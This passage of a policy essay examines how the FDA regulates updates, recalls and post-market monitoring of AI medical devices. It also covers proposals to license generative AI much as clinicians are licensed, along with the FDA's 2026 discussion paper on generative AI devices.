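Under Section 515C, when a company cites a device with a plan as the predicate for a new 510(k), the FDA must compare the new product with the predicate as it stood before any changes under the plan. This prevents a rival from matching its product to a version whose performance has declined. The comparison doesn't apply to the updates themselves, which are judged by the acceptance criteria in the Modification Protocol. If the maker later obtains a new clearance that covers its updated version, that version can also serve as a predicate.

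The plan for updating Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause), uses both a fixed standard and a moving one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device, but its results for subgroups of patients were compared with those of the prior version. For a first update, this makes no difference because the prior version is the original device. Over a series of updates, however, the program could slowly get worse for one group while its overall results still passed.

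Statisticians have looked for better ways to approve a long series of updates. Feng's method uses monitoring data to learn how readily to accept new versions. It also lets the program decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss, δ. If the permitted margin is ε, the average expected loss stays at or below δ + ε. In simulations and tests on real data, the method accepted good updates quickly when conditions were stable and abstained more when performance often fell. But the guarantee assumes that the patient population changes only within a known limit, and that someone establishes the correct answer for every patient in the monitoring sample, which hospitals often can't do.

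Feng later worked on the problem with FDA scientists in the research project *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which also deals with test data. A company may be unable to assemble a new test set for every minor update, but if it keeps using the old one, it may choose versions that happen to suit those cases.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the new route. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had an authorized plan.

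*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reports what the team found disclosed about each plan. The disclosures included a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They included all four for 72%, leaving about 12 of the 43 devices with at least one missing. Since the FDA expects every plan to include a list, a protocol and an assessment, the missing items may be absent only from the public record. Of the notification plans, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, and 30% included writing to users directly.

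Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Timing probably explains some of the low uptake, because the FDA did not finalize its guidance until nearly two years into the three-year period. Another likely reason is that a plan covers only what its maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), an article about similar plans in Europe, notes that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate changes when they submit their devices. A count of plans also can't show whether devices without one have got worse, or whether their makers had no significant changes to make.

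### Shachar and the critics

Shachar's closest work on this subject is *When Is a Change Significant?* (2022), written with Sara Gerke, Walker Morrell, Aaron Kirby, I. Glenn Cohen and Barbara Bierer. It is about the "update problem" of apps used in medical and behavioral research, rather than cleared devices on sale. An ethics board approves a study, and participants consent to it, based on the app as it is at the time. If the developer adds location tracking halfway through, the board has to consider whether that approval and consent still hold, regardless of the app's accuracy. Shachar had direct experience of such reviews from serving on an ethics board at the company Advarra from 2020 to 2023.

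Shachar also contributed to two National Academy of Medicine papers, one on AI outside hospitals and clinics (2020) and one on the adoption of AI in diagnosis (2022), and to a chapter on health care in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022). The papers have 11 and 12 authors and the chapter has five, so it is hard to attribute any one recommendation to Shachar. Shachar does not appear to have taken a position on predetermined change control plans.

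"Skating the line" raises a related concern about gradual updates to wellness products. The problem resembles the five small declines in the example above, but a change plan could not help here because the FDA can authorize a plan only together with a device, and wellness products have no FDA authorization.

Two of Shachar's co-authors on the research article, Gerke and Cohen, had already criticized the FDA's approach. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment and less on plans for future changes. They were concerned with whether an algorithm is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. In a 2020 article that the FDA cites in its guidance, Gerke and others called for a "system view" that includes the people and setting around the algorithm.

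Their argument is strong when a locked model performs worse because its patients have changed. The maker has modified nothing, so a plan for modifications may never apply. The argument is weaker for a bad update, because monitoring would catch it only after patients had been exposed to it, whereas a plan requires a test before release. The current guidance includes some of both approaches. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists real-world monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version among the matters the guidance covers. But these provisions apply through a plan, and roughly 19 in 20 recent AI devices don't have one.

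In *When Medical Devices Have a Mind of Their Own*, Boubker (2022) viewed the 2019 proposal more favorably. Boubker thought it placed effective limits on continuously learning algorithms while leaving makers room to adapt them, but did not sufficiently address cybersecurity, patient data, and safety and efficacy. On cybersecurity, Boubker cited a 2019 FDA warning that hackers might be able to change the settings of certain Medtronic insulin pumps and deliver too much or too little insulin.

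The current guidance addresses cybersecurity most fully, and Brown and Szewczyk include it among the things a maker should validate. The guidance partly addresses safety and efficacy, since the maker must set acceptance criteria in advance and the FDA must reach a decision on each modification. For a 510(k) device, though, that decision is still about substantial equivalence, so a plan does not make up for limited clinical evidence at the start. The guidance is weakest on patient data. The FDA asks whether training and test data represent the intended patients and whether the maker kept the two datasets separate, but neither check protects patients' privacy.

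Vokinger, Hwang and Kesselheim also wanted the FDA to disclose whether each device uses a locked or an adaptive algorithm. They had found that the maker of Illumeo, an image management system, advertised it as "adaptive", while the FDA's summary did not mention this. The agency now recommends that labeling tell users when a device incorporates machine learning and has a change plan, which is useful but doesn't quite tell them whether the algorithm is locked or adaptive. The researchers also suggested regular audits, or an authorization that expires after a period such as five years, so that regulators could review the accumulated changes. The FDA mentions no expiry date in its account of section 515C, so a maker that stays within its plan might never have to show the agency how its latest version compares with the one first cleared.

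## Monitoring software in use, and the proposal to license AI

After a device goes on sale, the FDA learns about problems mainly from reports that others submit. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The agency can order manufacturers of some riskier devices to study them after sale. It can also order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, though manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves.

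These powers work better for a pump that breaks than for software that has become slightly less accurate. If NeuroICH misses a bleed, the hospital may record a late diagnosis without anyone suspecting the program. Performance drift is even harder to report because it shows up only across many patients. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) cites an FDA estimate that people report only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices, and adds that processing a report can take months.

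### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of AI device recalls. In November 2024 the team matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices by clinical validation: none reported, a test on stored data, or a prospective trial.

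Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. The team counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall event, for a total of 182. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices generally, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended. After adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

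Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies is one of the most important causes of the recalls. The study can't establish that, because the researchers did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and a program running in 500 hospitals gives people more chances to notice a fault than one running in five. Wider use might also explain some of the difference between public and private companies, which the researchers suggest may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly.

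In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a weaker link. They followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher hazard of recall than devices with published studies, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. Devices that people had used incorrectly also seemed more prone to recall, again with wide uncertainty. Testing a program on stored scans before sale would not reveal incorrect use.

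Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective evaluation or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second idea resembles the expiring authorizations that Vokinger, Hwang and Kesselheim proposed. It would also help with devices that have never been recalled, since that may be only because nobody has checked them.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect performance drift, including changes in a model's inputs and outputs. The request covered which measures to track, where to get the data and what should trigger a response. It placed no new duties on makers, and the agency had apparently not settled on a standard method.

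### Overseeing AI like a nurse practitioner

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss had argued three years earlier that better data would not be enough for autonomous AI, meaning software that diagnoses or treats patients without a clinician's input. Besides the shortage of incident reports, they pointed out that real patients vary more than research subjects, which makes it hard to tell whether a product is working. They also argued that user feedback is less useful when the users are patients, who can't judge a diagnosis as well as a doctor, and that monitoring reveals bad care only after someone has received it.

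Their solution was to add a doctor. They would treat autonomous AI as a "physician extender", the term for clinicians such as nurse practitioners who extend what doctors can do. US states oversee nurse practitioners in three ways, and the paper adapts a version of each from one state's rules:

| Rule for nurse practitioners | State | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full practice, with no physician oversight | Massachusetts | The product works independently, within the functions and patient groups the FDA permits |
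| Reduced practice, in collaboration with a physician | Arkansas | A physician writes a protocol that sets which functions are on and how closely to check them |
| Restricted practice, under a physician's supervision | Florida | A physician reviews every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it takes effect |

Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA assign each product to one of the three approaches during review, considering the product's risk, the quality of the evidence and whether the data represented the intended patients. They suggest that the FDA could always require supervision for products for critical conditions, require at least collaboration for serious conditions, and let products for less serious conditions work alone. They don't say how the FDA should weigh the three considerations against one another.

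Their example is a program that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. A doctor checks every decision under supervision, but under collaboration might check every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child.

As a hypothetical example, if 2% of the program's prescriptions are wrong, 1,000 prescriptions contain about 20 errors. A doctor who checks every tenth prescription will catch about two of them, with a 13% chance of catching none. If the error rate doubles, the doctor should expect to catch four, but that result is hard to distinguish from bad luck at the old rate. Sampling by one doctor would therefore detect a collapse in performance but could easily miss drift, unless many practices pooled their results. The paper allows for this limitation by presenting physician oversight as a complement to data-based monitoring.

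The FDA would still decide whether a product could be sold and for what use. It could also change its level of oversight of a learning algorithm if a change in the algorithm's intended use required a new review. State medical boards could revoke a protocol or a doctor's authority to oversee AI, although the authors are unsure whether the boards would want this job. Medicare could make compliance a condition of payment.

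The paper divides responsibility for biased algorithms in a similar way. The FDA would check whether the training and validation data were representative. Hospitals would judge whether those data matched their own patients, and doctors might need special training to recognize biased output. Patients would have a smaller role because the authors think they lack the medical knowledge to monitor a product.

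The weak point of the supervisory model is that it requires clinicians to check every output. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes an argument by Price, who wrote the 2022 volume introduction with Shachar and others. He argues that clinicians often fail to spot flawed models, even with tools designed to expose the flaws, because they know little about AI, tend to trust automated advice and are short of time. An expert quoted in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, called it unrealistic to ask burnt-out clinicians to audit every output.

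The comparison with nurses also depends on the software being competent, which regulators would need to establish. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that letting nurse practitioners work independently increased access to care without lowering its quality. They predict similar benefits from independent AI, and perhaps larger ones, because software can treat many patients at once. But the nurses in that research were already trained and qualified, and a software fault can also affect many patients at once.

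### The licensure model

In November 2025, Shachar extended the comparison to training and licensing, which the 2022 paper had left out. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) proposed licensing generative AI much as states license clinicians. Congress was considering a bill to let AI prescribe drugs without human approval. Bressman and colleagues thought independent practice might "still be a stretch", but noted that clinicians were already using large language models to support diagnosis and treatment.

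They argue that these models are hard to regulate under the device framework for three reasons, which Dattani (2025) sets out in *From Software to Practitioner*. Developers update the models often, and fine-tuning or a policy change can alter their behavior, which fits poorly with one-time review and fixed change plans. A model that can read scans, set doses and counsel patients has no narrow intended use to put on a label. And when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third adds a plug-in, it is unclear which company answers to the FDA.

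Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduced the article's table of stages. As a hypothetical example of how the stages fit together, a developer might want clinics to use its general-purpose model to read chest scans, adjust blood pressure drugs and answer patients' questions.

1. **Tests.** The developer applies for a license for the base model and names the competencies it wants covered. The model takes a test for each, the equivalent of national board examinations. Suppose it meets the standard for blood pressure and patients' questions but not for scans. Scan reading would then presumably stay outside the license.
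2. **Supervised pilot.** The model works under supervision in an accredited "implementation center", which the authors compare to a residency.
3. **Scope of practice.** The license lists the model's permitted functions, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy. It might answer routine questions alone but need a clinician to approve any change of dose.
4. **Hospital credentialing.** Each hospital's AI committee decides how much of that scope to allow. A hospital with many kidney patients might turn off dosing advice for them. It would track its own results and could deactivate the model.
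5. **Yearly retesting.** The model takes updated tests every year, and the licensing board reviews measures of its performance with patients.
6. **Discipline.** The board investigates complaints. It can put the model on probation, require a fix, or suspend or revoke the license, and it records its actions in a public database.

Liability depends on the model's autonomy. If a clinician approves a bad dose that the model recommended, the clinician and the hospital are liable. If the model wrongly reassures a patient while answering questions without a clinician, the developer is liable, including for malpractice. The authors expect this clarity to make insurance for AI possible.

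They would prefer to give the licensing job to a new federal board. Failing that, the FDA could keep assessing products before they reach patients, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states. Others would monitor the products in use, with state medical boards handling discipline and a federal body keeping the boards' standards consistent.

Press coverage does not appear to quote Shachar on the proposal. Penn LDI interviewed Bressman, and Shachar's center posted an extract of Trang (2025), *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, that quotes a health system executive. The article that made the proposal is therefore the only reliable source for Shachar's position, and the views Bressman added in interviews are Bressman's own.

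### Objections and support

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility, but think it leaves critical details unresolved. They expect some central regulation to remain necessary, because someone must still assess each model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. They call liability a "thorny question" and doubt whether licensing bodies could develop the expertise to judge AI. They also think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, so a program like NeuroICH might never need a license.

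Keeping a premarket role for the FDA, as the article proposes, partly addresses the first point. The article's position on liability is clear but open to challenge, because it makes clinicians and hospitals responsible for the riskiest functions of a product they did not build and may not be able to inspect.

Yearly retesting also looks too slow for models that change as often as the authors say. If a developer updated its model every month, patients could encounter 11 untested versions between tests. Automated tests are easy to repeat, so a board could require them at every update. It is harder to judge what a pass shows about a model. A doctor who passes an exam has also spent years with patients, so examiners can assume many basic skills that they don't test. A model may answer difficult questions well and still fail at something the examiners didn't think to test. The supervised pilot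 is meant to catch such failures, but the table does not specify its length or the number of patients.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing and gave more detail in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman described their version in an interview with Penn LDI, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as high as the recent human median on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Clinicians would then review its cases in the clinic until it had treated a set number of patients adequately. Its license would last one or two years and might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the system using fees from developers, and the office's certification would bind the states.

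Bergman argues that AI which only assists doctors cannot make up a shortage of tens of thousands of them, because the number of doctors still limits how many patients they can treat. Software that handles some care alone could. This is a good reason to want a route to autonomy, but a clinic without doctors, like the one in the example, has nobody on site to review the AI's cases. Bressman, Shachar and their co-authors avoid this problem by holding the pilot in accredited centers, but patients there may differ from those in a rural clinic. Either way, hospitals and clinics would need to check results locally. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good performance elsewhere.

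Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, offered a narrower alternative in October 2026. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb wants Congress to write specific rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He thinks the government should neither regulate these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS that they supported the plan. It would suit a hospital that builds a model from its own records, but it would not address general-purpose models that a technology company sells to thousands of clinics, which are the main concern of the licensure proposal.

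### The FDA's competency idea

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the agency was considering a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's explanation that generative AI may have too many inputs and outputs for it to be practical to test a representative sample, as regulators usually do with software.

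The discussion paper rates each device on how independently it acts and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. A device that scored high on both would need the most evidence. The paper treats autonomy as part of what makes a product risky. Morrell and colleagues had also wanted oversight to depend on risk, but they treated autonomy as something for the FDA to grant after assessing the product.

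Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, an account by a consultancy, describes two stages of evaluation. The first is automated testing outside the clinic on ten elements, which span safety, clinical proficiency, performance in new settings and the conduct of AI agents. The second is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five methods in order of rigor:

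- evaluation on past cases
- "shadow deployment", in which the device typically runs alongside normal care without affecting it
- interactions with standardized patients, usually actors following a script
- review of the device's output by clinicians
- prospective studies

Not every device would need a prospective study, so this approach would not necessarily produce the outcome trials that most AI devices lack.

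The two stages closely resemble the tests and supervised pilot in the licensure proposal, but the resemblance is weaker afterward. The FDA would still authorize a device, and *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten, describes monitoring of both the maker's product and its underlying foundation model but doesn't mention a license that a board could suspend. To address divided ownership, the FDA suggests letting the developer of a foundation model file technical information that device makers can refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. This makes it clearer than the licensure article does who is responsible to the regulator, but it may be a heavy burden for a small company building on a model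 it can't inspect.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, as Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. It is already testing a similar approach in a pilot called TEMPO. According to the health company Empirical Health, the FDA lets selected makers of digital health devices supply them to patients before authorization while collecting safety and effectiveness data that can support a later application. The FDA expected to choose up to 10 makers in each of four clinical areas. TEMPO is the nearest existing equivalent to an AI residency, although a maker that completes it must still seek ordinary authorization. Accepting more uncertainty before sale is sound only if the later monitoring works, and the low rate of incident reporting is a reason to require planned data collection,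 as TEMPO does.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance.

By November 2026 the FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that is not legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, asked for predetermined change control plans, accountability for manufacturers and joint federal and state "sandboxes" for testing products (Pennic,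 *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, the groups say, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The licensure article would hold developers responsible only where a model works with some autonomy. For high-risk functions, it would leave liability with the supervising clinician and the hospital, which these groups represent.
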